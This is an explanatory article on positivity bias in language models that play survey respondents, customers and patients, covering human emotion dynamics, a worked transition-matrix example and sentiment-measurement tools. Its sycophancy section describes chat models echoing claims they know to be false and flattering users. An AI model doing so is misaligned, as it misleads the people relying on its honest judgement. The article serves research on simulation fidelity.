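# Positivity bias in language models that simulate people, and how it distorts emotional dynamics

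## What positivity bias means when a language model plays a person

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers and companies use these models to play survey respondents, customers complaining to service desks, patients describing symptoms, and members of an online crowd chatting with one another. The simulated people usually sound more pleasant and less angry than real people do in the same circumstances, a tendency known as positivity bias.

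### How a chat model comes to play people

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build a chat model. The first stage, pre-training, produces a base model by training it to predict how a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, continues from its opening. To continue a forum quarrel well, the base model's text has to match how each participant writes and what each one wants, so the model learns to write as many different characters, real and fictional.

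Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the model until the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Much of this work is preference training, in which people, or models standing in for them, rate alternative answers, and the training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is one of the characters the base model can already play, which post-training selects and refines. They consider this account useful but perhaps incomplete. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an experiment that fits it. The experiment identified a direction in the internal activity of chat models that corresponds to the Assistant, then shifted the activity of two of the models' base versions, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, in that direction. The steered base models tended to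 continue openings such as "My job is to" as helpful human characters.

A chat model asked to play a furious customer has a helpful character by default. The usual method is to write a persona, a description of the person to play ("You are a 54-year-old nurse whose flight home has just been cancelled"), and let the model act it out. Another method bypasses the Assistant and has the model predict the user's side of a dialogue. Post-training can still change the user's turns somewhat, even though it normally scores only the Assistant's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a coin flip led either to a harmless task or to another one. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both sides of the coin even odds, while the post-trained version gave better odds to whichever side led to the harmless task. The definition of positivity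 bias does not depend on how much of it comes from preference training.

In the simplest use, a model plays a single respondent, answering a question as a given persona. User simulators play the human side of a conversation to test or train another AI system, because real testers are slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, list customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the settings, and note that a simulator often writes the user's messages and then grades the system that answered them. It is doubtful how well such simulators match people, even leaving emotion aside. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap in behaviour.

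Teachers of medicine and psychotherapy can use simulated patients to let trainees practise without hurting anyone. This works only if the simulated patients are as frightened or curt as real ones. When several agents talk to each other, each agent's message becomes part of what the next one reads. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), a study of simulated chatrooms, suggests that agents can amplify one another's optimism this way.

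### Valence, arousal and expression

Psychologists often describe an emotion by two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, from negative to positive, and arousal is how activated it is, from calm to agitated. James Russell's circumplex model of 1980 puts valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one, and arranges emotions around a circle. Fury is at the upper left (unpleasant and agitated), gloom at the lower left (unpleasant and sluggish), excitement at the upper right and contentment at the lower right. Positivity bias concerns valence. When a simulated widower's rage gives way to listless grief, his arousal has fallen a long way, but his valence may not have risen at all.

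All of this concerns the emotion a text expresses, not whether its author feels it. Marks and Vollberg (2026; a different Marks) make the same reservation about their data in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked nine chat models and one base model how winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine chat models gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. People in the same kind of task rate gains and losses roughly equally strongly.

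But when Marks and Vollberg put all the sums into one prompt for two of the models, the extra weight on gains vanished in one and reversed in the other. The same model can therefore express quite different valence about the same event depending on how it is asked, so a comparison with people also has to keep the way of asking constant.

### The bias as a difference

With valence in hand, the definition is a subtraction. For a situation *s* and a kind of person *k*:

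bias(*s*, *k*) = mean valence of the model's text − mean valence of human text

where both texts come from situation *s*, and the model is playing a person of kind *k*.

In an invented example, messages are scored for sentiment from −1 to +1. Real passengers whose luggage has gone missing average −0.5, and simulated passengers in the same position average −0.2. The simulated passengers are still plainly unhappy, but the bias is +0.3 because they are less unhappy than the real ones. After a free upgrade, real and simulated passengers both average +0.6, so the bias is zero even though the messages are cheerful.

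The number therefore depends on the model, the kind of person it plays and the situation. By definition, it can also be zero or negative. The chatroom study found that simulated conversation was significantly more positive than human conversation, except on one of the datasets, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ detectably from people.

Measuring positivity bias requires comparing simulated and real people in the same situation, which is difficult to arrange. Comparing simulated complaints with a general sample of social media posts would confuse the model's habits with the difference between complaining and chatting. Zhou and colleagues matched the situations much more closely by giving 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI agent to talk to. But the human participants were also playing a part, and someone pretending to want a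 flight to Seattle has less reason to lose their temper than someone who needs to get there. If this made the role-players milder than real customers, the comparison understates the bias.

### Why the human baseline is not zero

Measuring a model's positivity bias requires comparing its output with human text rather than with a neutral baseline, because human text is also more positive than neutral.

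Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, assembled 24 collections of text in 10 languages, drawn from books, news, social media, subtitles, song lyrics and the web. They took the 5,000 to 10,000 most frequent words from each collection and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, on a scale from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). They collected 50 ratings per word, about five million in all. The median word scored above 5 in all 24 collections. The positive bias was nearly the same among common and rare words, so a handful of very common pleasant words does not explain it.

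A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore produce text above neutral in most settings, and its positivity bias would be exactly zero. The zero point is wherever people are. (Dodds and colleagues use the phrase "positivity bias" for the lean of human language itself, measured from the midpoint of their scale. In work on simulated people it means the gap between the model and the people.)

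Their result also does not supply a universal baseline to subtract. The raters saw single words out of context, so "good" counts as pleasant even in the phrase "no good". Dodds and colleagues also stress that many texts skew negative. The last tenth of *Moby-Dick* scores well below its first quarter, mainly because words like "missing", "die" and "evil" become more frequent. Complaint letters presumably have a low baseline too, and measuring it requires complaint letters written by people.

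*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) makes the right kind of comparison for single respondents. It uses real people's answers as the reference text and identifies the words that make the simulated answers more positive. The simulated respondents used words such as "freedom" and "harmony" more often than real people did, and words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often. The study calls this a "Pollyanna Principle", an old name for the positive bias in human language, but it measures how much more positive the simulated answers are than real people's.

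### Sycophancy, politeness, flatness and over-engagement

Several other habits of chat models look like positivity bias and often occur with it. The invented lines that follow, about a passenger with a lost suitcase, show how they differ.

Sycophancy is the habit of siding with the other speaker at the cost of honest judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves toward the cue, and independent judgement suffers. Warmth, politeness or empathy alone do not qualify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) divides the habit further, into echoing a claim that the model demonstrably knows to be false and flattering the user, and treats them as separate behaviours. Now suppose the passenger's persona mentions a tracking message that places the suitcase in Lisbon, and a friend remarks that airlines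 never find lost bags. The simulated passenger answers:

> "You're right, they never do. I won't see it again."

A simulated person can be both sycophantic and thoroughly gloomy, because sycophancy follows the other speaker's valence. It makes the simulated person's text more positive when the partner is cheerful and more negative when the partner is despairing.

Politeness concerns how a speaker treats the listener, whatever the news:

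> "Could you please make a note that I buried my father this morning in borrowed shoes? Thank you."

The research literature does not always distinguish politeness from positivity. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real ones, uses the phrase "positivity bias or politeness alignment" as if the two were interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues report that 49.0% of the turns written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were polite, against 15.3% of human turns. This large gap in politeness does not establish a gap in valence, since the funeral message above would count as polite too. They also observed that real customers were more accusatory ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators tended to change approach courteously. That is better evidence about valence, though it rests on word matching that the researchers call approximate.

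Flattened emotion is a narrowing of range:

> "The suitcase did not arrive. I would like to know where it is."

There is nothing positive in this. Yet if real passengers are livid, a flat simulated passenger comes out above them, and the subtraction gives a positive number. A little algebra separates the cases. Let *h* be the valence that people express in some situation, and suppose a flat model shrinks every emotion toward a middle value *c*, keeping only a fraction *r* of the distance. The model's valence is then *c* + *r*(*h* − *c*), and its difference from people is

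(1 − *r*)(*c* − *h*).

This is positive where people are unhappier than *c* and negative where they are happier. A model with a steady positive lean behaves differently, because it adds roughly the same amount everywhere. Let *c* be 0, let *r* be one half, and compare this flat model with one that always adds 0.3:

| Situation | People | Flat model | Model with a steady lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost suitcase | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
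| Free upgrade | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

The two models play passengers with lost suitcases identically and differ only in how they play happy passengers. A study that samples only complaints can show that simulated customers are too positive about complaints, which is a positivity bias under the definition, but it cannot show that the same model would be too positive about anything else. This limit matters because much of the evidence on simulated customers comes from service conversations.

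Over-engagement, finally, is an excess of willingness to take part:

> "I am furious, and I have eleven more questions, so let's go through them one at a time."

Real customers often type only a few words or leave. In data from Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of human turns were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Models can also differ from people when they rate conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants and put the intention to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than they did, on a scale with only a few steps. It also rated the agent as far more human-like. But it rated the agent's success at the task 0.15 points lower than people did, which is hard to explain by a general positivity bias. The inflated intention to return wrongly predicts what people will do. Excess positivity may contribute to that error, but it still needs to be measured separately.

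### What models can express and what they express by default

Chat models with a positivity bias may still be able to write unhappy text. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, tested this ability directly with nine models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. They chose 12 evenly spaced points around Russell's circle, gave each model the coordinates of each point (for example, arousal 0.866 and valence −0.5), and told it to answer as a character in that state. Each model answered the same ten open questions in every state, such as "What does freedom mean to you?" A separate classifier, which other researchers had trained on Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotion categories, classified the emotion in each answer, and Ishikawa and Yoshino placed the result on the same circle.

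Their score was the cosine of the angle between the requested and detected emotions, so 1 meant a perfect match, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite emotion. GPT-4 averaged 0.542, GPT-4 Turbo 0.530 and Llama 3 70B 0.528. A score of 0.5 means a typical miss of 60 degrees, roughly the distance between neighbouring emotions such as joy and excitement. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.147, not far above the researchers' baseline of 0.061, which was computed from the average of the emotion labels. In one of their examples, it failed to express displeasure when told to.

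These scores probably understate what the better models could do, because the classifier reached only 0.680 even on human comments with known labels. But the test ignored how strong an emotion was and had no human participants for comparison, so it cannot show that the models' anger resembled people's anger. It does show that by 2024 several models could produce recognisably negative text on request.

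A persona for a simulation seldom includes an instruction like "be angry". It gives a situation (the suitcase is missing, the test results are back) and leaves the emotion open, or it gives an opening mood that has to develop as the conversation goes on. Positivity bias concerns what the model writes in these cases. A model that follows "be angry" perfectly may still be too positive without that instruction. How a mood develops over many turns needs separate study, because a simulated person can start at the right valence and still show positive drift, meaning that their valence rises more over the conversation than a real person's would.

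### A hard case: essays that became more positive and more negative

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report a result that is hard to classify under the definition. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. They gave the drafts and comments to three chat models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models were editing rather than playing a person, but the comparison between human and model is unusually close because both revised the same drafts using the same comments.

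The researchers counted emotion words with a standard word list. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any category by less than 5%, while the models' revisions raised positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%. The paper's introduction describes both increases as "roughly doubling", which overstates these figures. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift toward "more positive, optimistic terms", but since negative words also increased, the models may just have added more emotion of every kind.

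How much more positive a revision appears depends on how one combines the counts of positive and negative words. Suppose a draft has 4 positive and 2 negative words per hundred, and these increase by 45% and 31%, the middle of the reported ranges. The revision then has 5.8 positive and 2.6 negative words. The balance, positive minus negative, rises nearly 60%, from 2 to about 3.2, while the positive share of emotion words rises only from 67% to 69%. If a text starts with more positive than negative words, its balance rises even when both kinds grow by the same proportion, so text that has only become more emotional can appear more positive. The previous section on human language gives reason to expect most texts to start that way.

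Part of the increase may not reflect a change in the essays' mood. The same revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and determiners (words like "the" and "this") by 25 to 50%, and added many adjectives. Pronouns and determiners don't count as emotional in such word lists, so replacing them with adjectives and nouns raises the share of both positive and negative words.

An earlier study points away from positivity. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) looked specifically for a positivity bias when older open models improved argumentative texts, including essays from the same collection. It gave each text one overall score, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. For the main model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the average fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114. The score dropped by more than a fifth in 335 texts and rose by more than a fifth in 211. Huber and Niklaus concluded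 that the model was moving the texts toward neutral, although short German texts became much more positive. The two studies differ in models, instructions and measures, so neither refutes the other. An overall score can also stay nearly the same when positive and negative words both become more frequent.

The arguments in the edited essays are better evidence of positivity than the word counts. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the judgement but left the emotional vocabulary about the same. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revisions tended to drift toward support for the technology. This is a more favourable stance, but not necessarily a more pleasant emotion, since a person can support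 self-driving cars and still write angrily about them.

On the published figures, the essays show a clear increase in emotional vocabulary and at most a modest tilt toward the positive. Percentage changes in two separate word counts are not enough to establish positivity bias. That requires subtracting the mean valence of the student's revision from that of each model's revision of the same draft.

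## How people's emotions change over time

We can't judge whether a simulated person cheers up too quickly without knowing how quickly real people do. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. These reports describe what people feel, but a conversation shows only the emotions they express. To study expressed emotion, researchers label the emotion in each line of collected dialogues.

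### Variability, inertia and the return to a baseline

Two people with the same average mood can differ in how widely their moods range and in how long each mood lasts. Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach (2022), in *Measuring affect dynamics*, give formulas for the usual measures. Variability is the standard deviation of a person's reports, which ignores their order. Emotional inertia is the correlation between each report and the next:

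inertia = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *M*)(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *M*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *M*)²

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th report and *M* is the person's average. Suppose one person reports −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 and another reports −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the first has an inertia of 0.5 and the second −0.83.

Inertia is hard to measure in an individual. Pirla and colleagues used data from 7,016 app users who had each reported their happiness at least 50 times, and tested how closely smaller samples of each person's reports matched the average and inertia calculated from the full record. They counted an estimate as minimally accurate when its typical error was no larger than the typical difference between people. Three reports were enough for the average, but inertia needed more than 30. A simulated chat of a dozen turns is therefore too short to measure the character's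 inertia.

In *What happens at night?*, Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025) measured how fast moods fade. Their 254 participants, adults from the Bronx in New York, answered 31,255 prompts, rating feelings such as anger and joy on a slider. Over the average gap of 2.6 hours between prompts, 28% of a departure from a person's baseline, or usual level, carried over for negative feeling and 35.5% for positive feeling. Without new events, someone whose negative feeling is 20 points above baseline would, on average, be 5.6 points above it at the next prompt and 1.6 at the one after. Each person has their own baseline, and the study's statistical model also let it differ from day to day.

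The same rate of fading does not predict how moods change overnight. At that rate, about 0.001 of a negative departure would remain after the average overnight gap of 13.7 hours, but Lücke and colleagues found that 0.189 remained. Even leaving out the time people spent in bed did not explain the difference, so the researchers concluded that moods fade differently at night.

High inertia interests clinicians because it may mean that a person's emotions no longer respond to what happens. *Emotional Inertia and Psychological Maladjustment* reports two naturalistic studies in which people with low self-esteem or depression had higher inertia in both positive and negative emotions. *Emotional Inertia Prospectively Predicts the Onset of Depressive Disorder in Adolescence* (Kuppens, Sheeber and colleagues, 2012) found that high inertia also came before a first episode of depression.

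A bad mood can last because the bad events last. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* (Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens, 2016) controlled for differences in events by showing everyone the same ten film clips in the same order. Samples of 100 and 202 students rated their feelings 21 times. Students with higher inertia, meaning their feelings carried over more from one rating to the next, still tended to have lower well-being. The link was stronger for negative emotions than for positive ones, and differences in average mood and variability did not explain it.

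The link is not uniform, though. Lücke and colleagues found that negative feeling had higher inertia during the day in people with more neuroticism or perceived stress, but they found no significant relation between this inertia and depressive symptoms. Persistent positive feeling may even help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When emotions persist*, followed 140 adolescents through phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. Those whose inertia of negative feeling rose had more depressive symptoms later, and those whose inertia of positive feeling rose had fewer.

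### Which emotion follows which

Inertia describes how long an emotion lasts but not what replaces it. In *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics*, Thornton describes a 2017 study with Diana Tamir that compared real emotion transitions with people's guesses about them. Thornton and Tamir calculated the real rates from existing collections of emotion reports, then asked online raters how likely someone feeling, say, excited was to feel happy next. The guesses tracked the real rates in all five data sets. A state's valence, its intensity, how social it is and how much thinking it involves all shaped the guesses and contributed to their accuracy. Similarity between the two states could not fully account for that accuracy.

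In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to rate every transition among 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days. The ratings became more uncertain as the interval grew, which fits experience-sampling findings that moods fade. The study also suggests that readers would notice if a simulated person's emotions followed an unlikely order, although none of these studies tested simulated people.

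In *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) analysed how emotions change from one line of conversation to the next. They used EmotionLines, a collection of 29,245 lines from the sitcom *Friends* and from Messenger chats. Five raters had given each line one of seven labels: neutral, joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust. The raters disagreed about 72.6% of the lines, so Inoshita and Ueno counted every rater's vote instead of using only the majority label. If three of five raters chose anger for one line and four of five chose sadness for the next, the pair adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the count of moves from anger to sadness.

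The chance that the next line carried the same emotion depended on who spoke it:

| Emotion | Same speaker continues | Another speaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Joy | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Anger | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sadness | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Anger was twice as likely to continue in the same speaker as to appear in the reply, while joy was about equally likely to do either. Valence also affected which emotion came next. An angry line led directly to a joyful one 8.3% of the time, about half as often as joy's overall frequency would predict. Disgust led to anger nearly twice as often as anger's overall frequency would predict. Shifts like a simulated customer going from fury to delight in one turn therefore do occur in real scripts and chats, but not often.

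These figures are lower than those from experience sampling would suggest. If a bad mood fades steadily and 0.28 of it remains after 2.6 hours, about 0.99 should remain after one minute. Yet the correlation between two consecutive lines by the same speaker was only 0.58 for anger and 0.41 for joy. The likely reason is that people do not express their mood in every line. A furious passenger, for example, still has to spell out a booking reference. Matching a simulated conversation to human data therefore requires data on how expressed emotion changes from one turn to the next, rather than on how feelings persist over hours.

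### Emotional contagion

When people talk face to face, they tend to mimic each other's expressions and postures, and their emotions converge. Simulated people usually have only text, so it matters whether text alone can spread emotion. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested this on 689,003 Facebook users during one week of January 2012. For some users, Facebook's software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

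When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Posts in the study averaged about 40 words, so the largest of these effects amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 posts.

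The two largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives 0.001 for the smallest, the rise in negative words, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 may be a misprint. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size. They also noted that the manipulation was weak, because it changed only the news feed and users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

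The experiment became better known for its ethics. Kramer and colleagues treated users' agreement to Facebook's data use policy, which is required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal, defended the decision to publish the paper and noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US rules on human research. But Verma was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

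Other researchers have looked for contagion without altering what people see. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn et al., 2014) found that rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. A shared event could not easily explain the change in the friends' posts, so the result supports contagion through text. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) raised the ethical problem of altering what people see and observed Twitter users instead. It compared the posts they had seen with a statistical model of what they would see without contagion.

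### Are real emotion transitions sparse?

"Sparse" is a tempting word for human emotional change, but it covers several claims that need separate evidence.

People feel some emotion most of the time, even if strong emotion is rare, as has been claimed. In *Emotions in Everyday Life*, Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015) collected 65,721 reports from 11,572 volunteers, mostly French, who ticked which of 18 emotions they were feeling. The volunteers felt at least one emotion 90% of the time: only positive emotions 41% of the time, only negative ones 16%, and both together 33%. Anger appeared in 10% of reports and fear in 5%.

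*Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* measures how strong feelings are, which ticking a box does not show. Across 10,667 momentary reports on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a large extent), anger averaged 1.11, fear 1.12, sadness 1.34 and happiness 2.05. With averages this low, at most about 4% of the anger or fear ratings can have been 4s, so intense anger and fear are rare in ordinary life. How often people report anger also depends on the sample and the questionnaire. In *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students*, only 1.2% of entries included it.

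Ordinary life is the wrong comparison for many simulations. Inoshita and Ueno also analysed Chinese television dramas, where an angry line was followed by another 65% of the time. At that rate, a run of anger lasts nearly three lines on average. They attribute this to the conventions of scripted television, but real arguments may resemble these dramas more than they resemble *Friends*. People often join a heated political thread because they are already angry, and strong emotion may be normal there, though none of these studies sampled such threads.

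Another claim is that a few of the possible transitions account for most changes in emotion. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Emotional World Model*, collected 10,850 changes of emotion from television series and short online videos. Nearly 80% of the changes ended in neutral, and more than 74% began in happiness or anger. More than half must therefore have gone from happiness to neutral or from anger to neutral, which are two of the 36 transitions the data set allows.

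The selection of changes produced some of this strong concentration. Song and colleagues kept only changes that began in a non-neutral emotion and came with a marked change in behaviour, which left out every move from neutral into an emotion. AI models also did the labelling. In EmotionLines the moves out of anger were more varied, with 8.3% of angry lines leading to joy and 8.0% to disgust, although split votes also spread each change over more of the possible moves. A safer conclusion is that people usually pass through neutral between emotions, except in sustained quarrels, where anger mostly leads to more anger.

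Most exposures to another person's emotion may change nothing visible. The small Facebook effects are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the same average could come from a slight shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people. The EmotionLines dialogues provide more direct evidence. When one speaker was angry, the next speaker was angry 15% of the time, which is about three times the overall rate of anger but still leaves 85% of replies that were not angry.

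A reply that is not angry may still express fear or hurt, so the 85% may include exposures that had an effect. Some of the 15% may have been angry about the same event as the first speaker, and Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge that their method cannot separate this from contagion. The claim is plausible for casual contact, where most people read a gloomy post and carry on, but much weaker for an insult aimed at the person who has to answer it.

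### A worked example with a transition matrix

A transition matrix makes it possible to compare people and simulations step by step. Each row of the matrix is a current state, and the entries in the row are the probabilities of each next state, including the same one again. The numbers below are invented:

| Current state | People: next is negative, neutral, positive | Simulation: next is negative, neutral, positive |
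|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Neutral | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.38, 0.60 |
| Positive | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 |

Suppose a conversation starts in neutral. To be positive two turns later, a speaker can pass through any of the three states on the way. For people, the chance is

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.13,

and for the simulation it is

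0.02 × 0.40 + 0.38 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.78.

With the states scored as −1, 0 and +1, the simulation shows positive drift, as its average valence rises from 0 to 0.58 after one turn and 0.76 after two. The human average stays within 0.01 of zero.

Over a long conversation, the shares of negative, neutral and positive turns settle where as many turns enter each state as leave it. For people, these long-run shares are about 15% negative, 70% neutral and 14% positive (they sum to 99% because of rounding). For the simulation, they are 2% negative, 13% neutral and 85% positive.

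In the long run, the simulation also changes emotional state too rarely. People change state on about 30% of turns and the simulation on about 18%, because it spends most of its time in a positive state that it rarely leaves. These rates come from multiplying each state's long-run share by the chance of leaving it, then adding the results. Early on, the simulation changes too often. From a neutral start, it changes state on the first turn 62% of the time, compared with 20% for people. Tests of the same model could therefore find simulated people too changeable if the tests are short and too steady if they are long.

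Inertia, the correlation between a speaker's scores on one turn and the next, does not show that the simulation's average is far too high, because it measures only departures from each speaker's own average. With the same scores, inertia is nearly the same for people (0.38) and the simulation (0.34).

### What the matrix leaves out

A matrix of this kind is first-order, meaning that the next emotion depends only on the current one. A customer who has been angry for ten turns therefore has the same chance of calming down as one who has just lost their temper. Inoshita and Ueno tested this assumption on EmotionLines by using the matrix to predict emotions two lines ahead. They scored the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities, with 0 for a perfect match. The mismatch averaged 0.039, lower than the 0.067 they got by ignoring the starting emotion, but it reached 0.093 for anger.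 Earlier turns seem to matter most for anger, which is also the emotion that simulated customers most need to reproduce accurately.

A matrix also leaves out events. A passenger whose suitcase turns up may go from anger to relief in one turn, and the matrix averages that turn with all the turns in which nothing happened. Lücke and colleagues found that more negative feeling carried over from one prompt to the next when something stressful had happened in between. Thornton raises a similar concern about the guessing study, whose raters didn't know who the person was, what they were doing or what was happening to them.

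Finally, a single matrix hides differences between people. *Emotion dynamics as indicators of maladaptive emotions in patients with cancer* reports ratings as series, each for one symptom in one patient, and in 17.9% of them the rating never changed across 70 prompts. If one speaker never changes state and another changes on 60% of turns, their pooled average is 30%, the same as the human figure in the worked example. A simulation in which everyone changed on 30% of turns would match that average without resembling either speaker.

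## How emotion in simulated and real text is measured

A transition matrix is only as good as the emotion labels behind it. People can label a few hundred messages by hand, but larger studies rely on word lists, trained classifiers or other language models, and all of these make mistakes. Since positivity bias is a difference between two averages, the mistakes that distort it are those that affect simulated and human text unequally:

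measured bias = true bias + (mean error on simulated text − mean error on human text)

A tool that scores every message 0.2 too high doesn't change the measured difference between simulated and real messages, but one that does this only to simulated messages creates a difference of 0.2 even when both groups express the same emotion.

### Word lists

The simplest tools look up each word in a list of ratings. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) asked ten people to rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" is rated 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER then adjusts the ratings with five rules. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a rating, as do words like "extremely", while words like "marginally" weaken it. A negation in the three words before a rated word usually reverses its rating. In a sentence with "but",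 VADER halves the ratings before "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

VADER adds up the adjusted ratings and squeezes the total, *x*, into a range from −1 to +1. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) gives the formula:

score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

Because *x* is a sum, longer messages get more extreme scores. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, so a message with one "okay" and no other listed word scores 0.23. A message five times as long with five "okay"s is just as lukewarm, but it scores 0.76. This matters because simulated people write long messages. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found that human patients with depression averaged 18 words per message, while simulated ones averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the simulator. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results removes most of the problem.

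Results also depend on the cut-off between neutral and positive. Hutto and Gilbert set it at 0.05, while *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.5. A message whose only word in the lexicon is "good" scores 0.44, which is positive under the first cut-off and neutral under the second.

On tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average of 20 human raters about as well as a single rater's did (0.88 against 0.89). It does much worse when a text conveys emotion without naming it. In a test on such passages reported in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), the median score had the wrong sign for six of eight emotions, including grief (+0.058) and amazement (−0.450). The passages were deliberately hard, but real customers also express anger without naming it, as in "third time I've called". If simulated customers write "I am very frustrated" instead,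 VADER will detect their anger more reliably than real customers' anger.

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, calculates what share of a text's words belong to categories such as positive emotion. The version that Hutto and Gilbert examined had 406 positive and 499 negative emotion words. It gave "okay" the same weight as "exceptional". It also left out emoticons and slang, so it probably misses more of the emotion in hurried human messages than in a chat model's standard English.

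The NRC valence-arousal-dominance lexicon rates about 20,000 English words on valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) explains that annotators saw four words at a time and picked the highest and lowest on one dimension. The lexicon's makers then converted these choices into scores. On the original scale from 0 to 1, "nice" has a valence of 0.93 and an arousal of 0.44. Arousal scores are generally less reliable. *DimStance* (2026) reports that people rating whole texts were less consistent about arousal than about valence, as earlier studies also found.

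The NRC lexicon does not account for context. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) asked readers to judge the valence of 50 words, first alone and then in sentences. Readers changed their own judgement of a word in 56.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for control words meant to keep the same valence. Öhman and Mohammad chose words likely to shift, so the rate in ordinary text should be lower.

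Many such errors cancel out over enough text. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites a finding that word-list scores follow the true course of emotion with an accuracy of 0.9 or more when each point averages at least 100 texts. A chat of a dozen turns is too short for this, but a researcher can average the scores for the fifth turn across 100 chats. Averaging does not remove an error that always shifts the scores of simulated text in the same direction.

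### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from texts that were labelled, usually by people. It can take the whole sentence into account, but it also learns the labellers' habits. Some classifiers have no neutral class, so they label even "My booking reference is KX4712" as positive or negative.

*The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) argues that trained classifiers tend to miss neutral messages, and that in customer service they overreact to offensive language and overlook polite complaints. This is a problem for measuring positivity bias because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's simulated customers were far more polite than real people. A classifier could therefore score the same complaint as less negative when a simulated customer makes it.

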